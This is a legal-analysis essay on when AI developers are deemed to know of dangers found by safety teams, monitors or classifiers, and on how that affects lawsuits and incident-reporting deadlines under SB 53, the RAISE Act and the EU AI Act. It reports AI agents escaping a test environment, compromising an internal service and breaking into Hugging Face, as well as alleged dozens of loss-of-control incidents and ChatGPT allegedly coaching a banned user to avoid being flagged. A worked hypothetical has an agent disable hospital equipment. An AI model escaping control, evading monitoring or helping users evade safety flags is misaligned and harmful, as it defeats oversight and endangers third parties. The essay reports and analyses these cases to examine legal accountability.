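When a developer writes a held-out test and its own employees run it, no one owes an outsider a duty of confidentiality, so a court would impute the result to the developer exactly as in variant A. This is true even though the test can have much the same controls as a barrier around a rival's secrets, such as a restricted folder, a list of people allowed access and an access log.

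The scientific purpose does help against an accusation of wilful blindness, because keeping questions from the training team is a recognised way to get a valid result and does not suggest that anyone was trying to avoid the truth. A developer that recorded this reason before the test would be in a better position than one that first gave it after a patient was hurt.

That reason applies only to the questions, however. Suppose the safety team asks the model 200 held-out questions about drug doses and the model gets 31 dangerously wrong. The team can tell the whole company about the 31 failures without revealing any of the questions. If it also tells the training team which drugs were involved, the engineers might correct the model's answers about those drugs without improving its answers about others. The safety team can reduce that risk by describing the type of mistake and writing new questions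 for the next round. Held-out testing doesn't require the team to keep the failures from the person who decides on the release.

High-level findings can also be too vague. If the summary mentions only "some weaknesses in medical answers", a product manager may not realise that the model could kill someone. The developer could not rely on the summary to show that it knew no more than that, because the evaluators' knowledge of the 31 answers also counts as the developer's.

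An outside evaluator's questions are different because they don't belong to the developer, so an employee who sees them in confidence may have to keep them from her colleagues. In the double-blind pilot, nobody at Google could see the questions, so no employee had knowledge of them that could be imputed to the company. If an evaluator then tells the developer without restriction that its model failed, the developer knows this regardless of who owns the questions.

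### Variant B

Suppose the other company in variant B makes software for hospitals. It tested the developer's model before release, using its own confidential prescribing questions, and found the dangerous doses. On 3 March it told the safety team, under an agreement that forbids the team from telling even its colleagues.

Imputation depends largely on who made the promise of confidentiality. If each team member promised the software company not to tell their employer, the exception for an outsider's confidence fits well. The developer cannot release them from that promise, and a court would probably not impute their knowledge to it. But companies usually sign such agreements themselves. A customer could then argue that the developer received the information through the people it chose to receive it, and merely agreed not to share it internally. The developer would reply that the software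 company would not have disclosed the information on any other terms.

The developer has the better argument if the software company insisted on the restriction to protect its questions or product plans, but a much weaker one if the developer itself asked for the restriction. A developer that invited its partners to report faults only to a team bound to secrecy would be using their confidentiality to keep the rest of the company from learning about those faults, and a judge would have good reason to treat the case like variant A.

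If the exception applies, a customer who sued for fraud over the word "safe" would probably fail unless someone who helped make the statement knew about the doses. A negligence claim might fare better, because the confidentiality agreement does not excuse the developer from ordinary testing. The software company found the problem by asking the model about prescriptions, and a careful developer might have done the same before releasing a model that answers medical questions.

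Depending on the agreement, the safety team may be able to act on what it knows without revealing it. Many confidentiality agreements restrict how the recipient uses information as well as who hears it. If the agreement forbids only disclosure, the team can recommend a delay without giving a reason. If it allows use for a stated purpose, such as improving the model's safety, a delay probably falls within that purpose. If it forbids all use, even an unexplained delay could be a breach, though the software company would find it hard to show that the delay had caused it any loss.

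The team could also run its own dosing test. If it had already planned one, it should go ahead, using its own questions. Any danger it found that way would be the developer's own information, so the team could share it with everyone. The developer would then know of the danger, as in variant A. Designing a test around the software company's tip is riskier, because that may count as using the confidential information, and copying the company's questions would be worse still.

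Pausing a release without explanation can also give the secret away, as a trading ban can at a bank. The product team might remember that a hospital-software company had been trying the model and guess what the company had found. A safety team that regularly pauses releases this way reveals less with each pause.

The simplest course is for the team to ask the software company on 3 March for permission to disclose the danger but not the questions that exposed it. The company has little reason to refuse, especially if it plans to sell a product built on the model. Better still, the original agreement could have let the team tell one named person with authority over releases that the model was unsafe for medical questions. Her knowledge would weaken any later argument that the developer did not know, but she would also have had a week to stop the release.

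## Dangers known to a safety team and lawsuits over what the company knew

Suppose the developer releases its model on 10 March, and a few weeks later a patient dies after taking a dose the model recommended. The patient's family sues, and their lawyers obtain the safety team's result of 3 March. In variant A, the two sides would argue about knowledge that never reached the product team. If the head of product had read the result and released the model anyway, they would argue about a decision made with that knowledge. An information barrier matters mainly to the first argument. People who sued OpenAI in 2026 have made both arguments, sometimes in the same complaint.

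### How much knowledge each claim requires

The family must prove different things for different claims. California's rules matter most here because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and many of the people suing it filed in California.

In a negligence claim, it is enough that the developer should have known of the danger. The family has to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and that a careful developer would have found the danger or acted on it. The result of 3 March would be excellent evidence, but the family could win without it. Duty is harder to establish when someone uses a product to hurt another person, because California law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third party's crime. The main exceptions are for defendants who helped to create the danger or had a special relationship with one of the people involved.

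A claim for failure to warn can succeed even if nobody at the company knew of the danger. In negligence, the developer must have known of it or had reason to discover it. Under strict product liability, which does not require carelessness, the danger must have been known or knowable from the science of the time.

Aiding and abetting, a claim in Garcia's suit against Google, requires that the company actually knew of someone else's wrong and gave substantial help. The claim would not fit the patient's death, because there was no other wrongdoer, but families have made it in cases where a chatbot user attacked people.

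Punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are awarded on top of compensation, are the hardest to get. Under section 3294 of California's civil code, the family needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, a director or a "managing agent" must have acted with that state of mind, or have authorised or approved the conduct. A managing agent is someone whose decisions ultimately set company policy. A junior tester doesn't qualify, so imputing her knowledge to the company is not enough.

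Internal tests can prove what a company knew if senior people have seen the results. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal, concerned a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver died and a thirteen-year-old passenger was severely burned. Ford's crash tests had revealed the fuel tank's weakness, and there was evidence that senior managers knew this when they went ahead with production. The court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages.

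A barrier could therefore help the developer. If it kept the dosing result from every senior manager, the family might win compensation but no punitive damages. However, senior managers usually approve the barrier, and a jury could find conscious disregard in that approval, at least if the managers understood that the policy would keep dangerous results from everyone able to act on them.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

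On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. According to one of the lawsuits described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police.

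The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team reviewed the conversations, found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. People who were at the school filed thirty further complaints on 2 September, alleging that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators. One teacher alleges that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, or somebody under him made the decision, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approved it. She pleads this "on information and belief", which means she believes it but cannot yet prove it.

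Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him, and that political and public relations factors played no part. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un a juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), the company says it concluded the case did not reach its threshold for notifying the police. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

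On either account, someone at OpenAI considered calling the police and decided against it. They made that decision despite what they knew, however that knowledge is best described, so a barrier between teams would not be a defense.

The dispute about who decided still matters to punitive damages. Altman is an officer, so proof that he approved the decision would meet one of the requirements of section 3294. If the investigators applied a written threshold and closed the file, the plaintiffs would need to show that someone senior consciously disregarded the danger, perhaps when setting the threshold.

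The aiding and abetting claim looks difficult to prove. The investigators may have known that a user was talking about gun violence, but the plaintiffs need to prove that OpenAI knew of the wrong it allegedly helped with. OpenAI had also closed her account in response. Its lawyers say that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account after OpenAI closed her first, and the company says it did not know about it until after the shooting. If so, no employee had knowledge of the account that a court could impute to OpenAI, even though her messages were on its servers. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* repeats a report by the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT advised her, through this account, on how to avoid being flagged again. The plaintiffs can argue that a careful company would have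 recognised a banned user who came back, which would help them in negligence but would not prove actual knowledge.

OpenAI's main defence does not depend on its having been unaware of the danger. On 18 November it and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, to dismiss the 41 suits then pending. According to Infobae, they argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that they had no duty to alert the police. They also pointed out that they are not licensed psychotherapists.

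This last point is a response to Mark Stacey, the husband of one victim, who had relied on a duty that California imposes on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the likely victim. Legislators later limited the duty to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim. Stacey's analogy is reasonable because people confide in chatbots and OpenAI had staff whose job was to assess threats. But a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and may learn about a threat from a few flagged messages, whereas a therapist knows the patient well. If Corley decides that OpenAI had no duty to act, the negligence claims based on its silence will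 fail regardless of how much it knew.

Judge Corley has not yet ruled on what the company knew. On 3 December she refused to keep the chat logs secret, apart from narrow redactions such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court is due to release the logs on 8 December. They should help outsiders judge how clear the warning was, but not determine who at OpenAI read it. On 17 December Corley will hear OpenAI's request to have the dispute tried in British Columbia.

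### Whether an automated flag counts as knowledge

OpenAI's staff reviewed the first Tumbler Ridge account, so that case does not raise the question of whether a flag that no one read counts as company knowledge. A suit by a stalking victim comes closer to that question. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint that Edelson PC filed in San Francisco on 9 April, Doe alleges that a former boyfriend used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to produce clinical-looking psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and business contacts.

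According to the complaint, OpenAI told the man on 28 August 2025 that it was closing his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account and was upholding the ban. The next day it told him that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his account, and it restored his access. Doe attributes the ban to an automated system and the reversal to a human member of the safety team.

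A court cannot impute a classifier's output to OpenAI as it would an employee's knowledge, because software is not an agent in the legal sense. A flag also shows only that something in the account matched a pattern, and any system monitoring so many people will raise false alarms. If a court treated every flag as knowledge that the user was dangerous, it would treat the company as knowing many things that were untrue.

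There is a good argument for giving flags some weight. Developers increasingly use software to do what human reviewers once did. If a company were deemed to know only what a person had read, it could reduce what it is deemed to know by automating more of its review, and DeMott thinks imputation should remove that kind of advantage. OpenAI also acted on this flag by closing the account and telling the man why, so it would struggle to argue that it had no warning. A court would probably treat an unread flag as evidence of what the company should have known, and find actual knowledge only if a person had looked.

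Doe alleges that a person reviewed the account. If so, whatever the reviewer read there counts as OpenAI's knowledge under the general rule, because reading accounts was the reviewer's job, and restoring the account would not change that. But a reviewer who read threats and honestly judged them harmless knew about the threats without knowing that the man was dangerous. That would weaken a claim requiring actual knowledge of the danger, though a jury in a negligence case could still decide that a reasonable reviewer would have kept the ban.

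It is unclear what the reviewer saw. Doe's lawyers state that the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when the reviewer restored it. But Doe knows of this title from a screenshot that the man sent her on about 25 September, nearly four weeks after the restoration. Elsewhere in the complaint, her lawyers present the title as a sign that he grew worse after the account was restored. She did not have his chat logs when she sued. If the conversation began in September, it is not evidence of what the reviewer knew in August.

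Her best evidence that OpenAI knew is an email she sent to its support and Trust and Safety addresses on 13 November 2025, in which she named the man, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. The support desk replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she alleges that she never heard from OpenAI again. Under the rule on formal notifications that DeMott describes, it should not matter whether the support desk passed the email to the right team, if the desk had authority to receive it. The email does not prove its claims, but it gave OpenAI a specific reason to look at the account again.

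The man was arrested in January 2026 and charged with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reported that OpenAI agreed to block his account but rejected Doe's other requests, including that it notify her if he tried to return. Most of her claims, such as negligence and failure to warn, require only that OpenAI should have known of the danger, so she can win them without proving that a flag counts as knowledge. To get the punitive damages she also wants, she will need to show that someone more senior than a reviewer or a support agent was involved.

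### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This case has more to do with knowledge that did not travel. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI sets out what its staff noticed and when:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
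- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July responders investigating an outage found that agents had compromised an internal service. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at that time that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.
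- Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network, and the next day it connected this with the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

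Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, he alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company misled the public about how closely it watched such tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

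Bonta and OpenAI differ on how the company found out. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI's report says its own staff detected the activity first, contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, worked out the connection and then informed Hugging Face. The difference affects how bad the monitoring looks, but either way OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it ended.

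Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. Ignoring a sign means making a decision despite knowing about it, as the on-call staff may have done in their advice on 27 June, while missing one means failing to notice it or pass it on. Under the general agency rule, what the team saw in May and what the on-call staff saw in June both count as OpenAI's knowledge, even if the leaders heard about neither. A court would not have to combine the two to find that OpenAI knew its agents could reach the internet without permission. Bonta needs to show only that something like the later attack was foreseeable, not that anyone in May knew it would happen.

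He may not have to prove knowledge for every part of his case. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a business can be liable for a statement that is likely to mislead the public, even if it believed the statement. So if the leaders thought their monitoring worked, that would not necessarily excuse their assurances about it.

Bonta blames weak monitoring and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A written firewall between the team that noticed the problem in May and the staff on call in June would have made his case stronger, because he could then have argued that OpenAI had arranged to keep its responders uninformed. OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports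 that OpenAI told CNBC it had published its own report and commissioned an independent one. The allegations are recent and no court has tested them.

### The incentive not to look

Much of the evidence in these cases comes from OpenAI's own safety work. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on the alleged advice of OpenAI's investigators, Doe on its classifier, and Bonta on warnings that its staff and monitoring tools picked up. A developer without investigators or monitoring would have left less evidence. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the company should test less, keep the results within a small group, or send them through the legal department.

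The best-documented example of this pressure is the case that dozens of US states brought against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win*, the states alleged that Meta had designed features that addict children while misleading the public about the risks. Meta's researchers had studied how its products affected teenagers, and their work became evidence. Meta tried and failed to end the case before trial, and it reached a settlement in August 2026.

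A senior Meta data analyst later told a Tennessee jury that he thought the company should not publish its user research because he had seen in a famous leak how people could misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. His testimony was about publishing research, not about doing less of it, and one employee's view does not establish how companies in general respond to lawsuits. But it suggests that researchers, as well as lawyers, worry about how research findings will look in court.

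### Sending results through lawyers

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential discussions with a lawyer out of evidence if their purpose was to get legal advice. It protects the discussion but not the facts discussed, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). If the safety team emails the company's lawyer on 3 March to ask whether it must warn customers about the doses, the email is probably privileged. But the patient's family can still question a tester under oath about the model's output. Copying in the lawyer also doesn't reduce what the company knows, because she is another of its agents and dealing with dangerous products is probably part of her job.

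The crime-fraud exception removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit or conceal a wrong. In the District of Columbia attorney general's case against Meta, Judge Yvonne Williams applied the exception to four documents dated between November 2022 and July 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes her finding that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" and "limit" their research, specifically to limit the company's potential liability. Meta called these "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions". It also said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

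In January 2026, Williams refused to change her order, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to redescribe the documents (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). In July, the District's highest court let the order stand. According to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*, Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have it set aside. That test is demanding, so the appeal judges may not have agreed with everything Williams decided.

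Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reported in January that a federal judge in California had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. The order's title, as listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, refers to "Four Meta Documents", so the two judges may well have disagreed about the same documents.

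The business groups behind that brief wanted Williams's ruling reversed. They cite, among other works, a 2023 guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Some such advice is legitimate. A lawyer who tells a researcher not to write "this kills people" after testing twenty prompts is asking for accuracy. But telling her to take out the twenty results would hide what she found, and a judge can find it hard to tell from an email which kind of advice the lawyer gave.

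A company that claims privilege too widely may have to review its claims. In September 2026 the California court ordered Meta to reconsider its claims over 300 documents. *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation used to log withheld documents. A month later Meta agreed to let an independent special master, a person appointed to help the court, re-examine possibly thousands more. A company also cannot always keep former staff quiet. *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses* (Eslinger, 2025) describes how Meta failed to stop a former researcher from giving evidence about matters it considered privileged.

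### Ignorance is also punished

A developer that tests less may still lose in court, because negligence and failure to warn do not require actual knowledge. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI without relying on any flag. She pleads that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the same shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's ignorance will have helped it if the court accepts this argument. Otherwise, plaintiffs will be able to use a developer's lack of a warning system as evidence against it.

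In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines alleges that Altman overruled his safety team to release GPT-4o early and squeezed months of safety tests into a week. An employee quoted in the complaint recalled that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. The alleged overruling suggests that OpenAI acted despite what it knew. Because a company that cuts its tests short may never find the danger, Lines can also use the week of testing to argue that OpenAI should have known more than it did.

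Eight state attorneys general took a similar approach when they sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it called its products safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general cite warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders that should have made the company aware of the dangers. An insider's warning is particularly damaging to a developer that then stops testing, because what would otherwise be an ordinary gap in its knowledge becomes close to wilful blindness.

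Still, the reply does not remove the incentive entirely. Aiding-and-abetting liability and punitive damages depend on what people actually knew or consciously disregarded, so a developer with fewer findings faces less risk from the most expensive claims.

Testing can hurt a company in court even if it takes the results seriously. A large red team may report hundreds of problems before a release, and the developer has to put off fixing some of them. After somebody is hurt, the problem that led to the harm looks obvious. The Tumbler Ridge investigators, or whoever decided for them, had to choose which violent conversations to report to the police, and nobody will sue over the harmless users whose names they kept private. A dated note explaining why the developer judged a risk acceptable is the best protection against hindsight, although it also proves that the developer knew about the risk.

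Legislators have dealt with similar incentives elsewhere. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it, since companies might otherwise leave the hazard in place. A 2005 federal statute on patient safety largely protects reports of medical errors from use in lawsuits when hospitals send them to specialist organisations, but patients can still obtain their ordinary medical records. A statute for AI developers could similarly protect the safety team's discussion of what went wrong and how to fix it, while letting the family prove what doses the model recommended on 3 March and who had seen them.

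## Reporting and disclosure duties that begin when a developer learns something

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI are arguing about what the company knew before the harm happened. Newer AI laws require developers to report certain incidents to a regulator within days or even hours of learning about them. If the reporting period starts only when an executive learns of an incident, an internal barrier that delays the news also delays the deadline, but if a tester's knowledge is enough, the delay leaves the company less time to report.

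### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering" it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

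The Act covers four kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

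Deception is not reportable if it happens in a test designed to provoke it, so a red team can do much of its work without producing anything to report. The dosing result in variant A is not reportable either, because nobody had suffered harm by 3 March and bad medical advice to one patient is not a loss of control.

The Act does not define "discovering", and the state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, has no guidance on it. The drafters could have defined it as the federal breach notification rule does under HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute. Under that rule, a hospital discovers a breach on the first day that anyone in its workforce, other than the person who committed it, knows of it or would have known of it by exercising reasonable diligence.

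The stronger argument seems to be that a safety tester's discovery of an incident starts the duty, though a developer could argue that California's legislators left out such words because they wanted only a considered finding by management to count. The duty falls on the developer, and the general agency rule would count the tester's discovery as the developer's own. The Act defines "covered employees" as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them finds an incident, it is hard to see why someone more senior must discover it too. The legislators also told courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing public authorities promptly.

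A better argument for the developer is that an engineer who notices a strange line in a log has not discovered an incident until she has some idea of what the line means.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions but has a shorter deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report, counted "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

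A committee or senior executive would probably make a determination. If only a determination started the clock, a developer could postpone its deadline by keeping the facts from them. The wording about reasonable belief removes that advantage, because the clock also starts when the developer learns the facts, even if no one has drawn the conclusion. The legislators probably chose these words deliberately. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the Act, already has a cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers, and its 72-hour deadline runs only from a determination.

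The Act still leaves open who has to learn the facts. A red-teamer's knowledge should be enough under ordinary imputation, but the facts may be scattered, as in variant C. Suppose one engineer knows that an AI agent escaped from a test, and a support worker knows that a hospital has complained about an intruder. Neither knows enough to form a reasonable belief. A court would have to decide whether to combine what they know, and the Science Applications judges would probably have been reluctant to do so. The regulator could settle the question first, using its power under the Act to make rules.

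### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. These periods start when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident".

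For the deadlines to apply, the developer must know that the incident happened and that its model was involved. They apply even if the developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm.

A barrier can delay that suspicion. Suppose a patient in Madrid dies after taking a dose the model recommended, and a relative writes to the developer's support desk. A safety tester who remembers the result of 3 March would suspect the model immediately, but a support worker who has never heard of it might assume the patient misread the answer. The developer could then say that nobody who knew of the death suspected the model, even though its own barrier had kept the result from the support worker.

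The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets similar deadlines for reporting incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in medicine or recruitment. The deadlines run from when the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, "becomes aware" of the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) repeats that phrase without explaining whose awareness counts, and it excludes incidents that developers of general-purpose models must report under Article 55. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

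Commentators disagree about whether the law covered OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to file its report. If the Code's five-day limit applied, the deadline would have been 25 July, because by OpenAI's own account its staff connected their agents with the attack on 20 July. Counting junior staff's knowledge would not bring that date forward, since nobody had made the connection earlier. But if the compromised internal service that responders found on 5 July was itself a serious incident, its deadline was 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

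### When a company is "aware" of a data breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after "having become aware of it". The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022* that a company is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may investigate briefly after a first warning before the 72 hours begin, but the Board also expects it to have systems for detecting breaches and reporting them to the right level of management.

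The guidelines do not specify how senior the person who knows must be, but a case against Twitter suggests that a company does not get extra time to report because it failed to pass the news on internally. A bug made some users' private tweets public. By 3 January 2019, Twitter's American company, which handled data for its Irish one, had recognised that this might be a reportable breach. Its staff then failed to follow their procedure for bringing in the data protection officer. The Irish company heard on 7 January, reported the bug the next day and argued that this was in time. Ireland's Data Protection Commission decided in 2020 that the Irish company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000 for late reporting and poor records.

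If a regulator treated an AI developer the same way, the deadline would run from the date a working escalation process would have delivered the news. That would be especially bad for a developer with a firewall, because its delay would result from a deliberate policy, whereas Twitter's resulted from a staff mistake.

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a German property company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be fined for breaking the GDPR because of what anyone did in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management didn't know about it. GDPR fines require intention or negligence, as do the AI Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models, so the court's reasoning may well apply to the AI Act's fines too.

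The analogy with data breaches is weaker in other respects. Security staff can often establish within days whether strangers could open a database, but working out whether a model contributed to an injury, or was out of its developer's control, may take much longer, and reasonable engineers may disagree. The GDPR also allows a company to report after 72 hours if it explains the delay, while neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. The Board's guidelines do not bind courts in Europe or California.

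### Twelve days behind a barrier

An example with dates shows how much depends on whose knowledge counts. Suppose a developer covered by both American laws has also signed the European Code. On Wednesday 7 April 2027 (day 0), one of its red-teamers reads the logs of a cybersecurity test. The logs show that an AI agent escaped from the test environment, broke into the network of a hospital in Lyon and switched off equipment. In a message in the same file, the hospital reports that a patient was seriously injured. The agent is no longer running. On 12 April (day 5), the safety team agrees that this was a loss of control that caused injury. A firewall policy forbids the team to tell anyone else without approval, and the responsible executive does not hear about the incident until 19 April (day 12).

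The table gives the reporting deadline under each view of whose knowledge starts the reporting period. The deadlines are based on calendar days and don't include any extension for weekends.

| Duty | Red-teamer's knowledge (7 April) | Safety team's conclusion (12 April) | Executive's knowledge (19 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 22 April | 27 April | 4 May |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 10 April | 15 April | 22 April |
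| EU Code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 12 April | 17 April | 24 April |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, 15 days | 22 April | 27 April | 4 May |

If the red-teamer's knowledge counts as the developer's, then by the time the executive hears, the developer has missed New York's deadline by nine days and the European deadline for a cybersecurity breach by a week. Both deadlines have also passed if the reporting periods began when the safety team reached its conclusion. California's longer period leaves the developer at least three days to report.

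In New York, the earliest date is also the most likely, because the file gave the red-teamer facts sufficient for a reasonable belief. In California, 22 April is the only safe date, although the developer could argue that nobody had discovered a critical safety incident until the team checked the logs. In Europe, the guidance on data breaches would probably allow a day or two for checking, but not the week in which the information stayed behind the firewall.

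The 24-hour rule is perhaps the best argument against counting only the executive's knowledge. If the agent had still been inside the hospital's network on 7 April, and the red-teamer's knowledge counted, both American laws would have required a warning by 8 April. If only the executive's knowledge counted, the developer could have waited until 20 April. Legislators who set a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life can hardly have intended to allow that delay.

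### Carrying facts to the people who sign

The SEC's Rule 13a-15 requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to maintain "disclosure controls and procedures". These include procedures for giving management information that the company may have to disclose, in time for them to decide what to publish. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify in each quarterly and annual report that they are responsible for these controls and have evaluated them.

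The SEC applied the rule in 2021 to First American Financial, the parent of the title insurer in the Kirk case. On 24 May 2019 a journalist told the company that a flaw in its document-sharing application had exposed more than 800 million images, some showing Social Security numbers and financial details. First American gave the press a statement that evening and made a filing with the SEC on 28 May. The senior executives responsible for both did not know that the company's security staff had identified the flaw in a January test report, or that the company had failed to fix it within the time its own policy allowed.

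The SEC found that First American lacked controls to ensure that such information reached the people deciding what to disclose, but it did not accuse anybody of lying. The company paid $487,616 without admitting or denying the findings. The executives' ignorance, which would have been a good defence in a fraud case like the one against Exxon, was the violation here.

First American settled, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning, and in 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer took a narrower view in the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had compromised. SolarWinds staff had underrated the seriousness of earlier incidents, so the executives responsible for disclosure never heard about them. Engelmayer dismissed the claim about disclosure controls because the company had a reasonable system for escalating incidents, and mistakes in using it did not make the system deficient.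 The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Engelmayer's reasoning would help a developer whose tester misjudged a finding, but it would help much less if an information barrier had prevented escalation, because then the system itself would be at fault.

### Anthropic as a listed company

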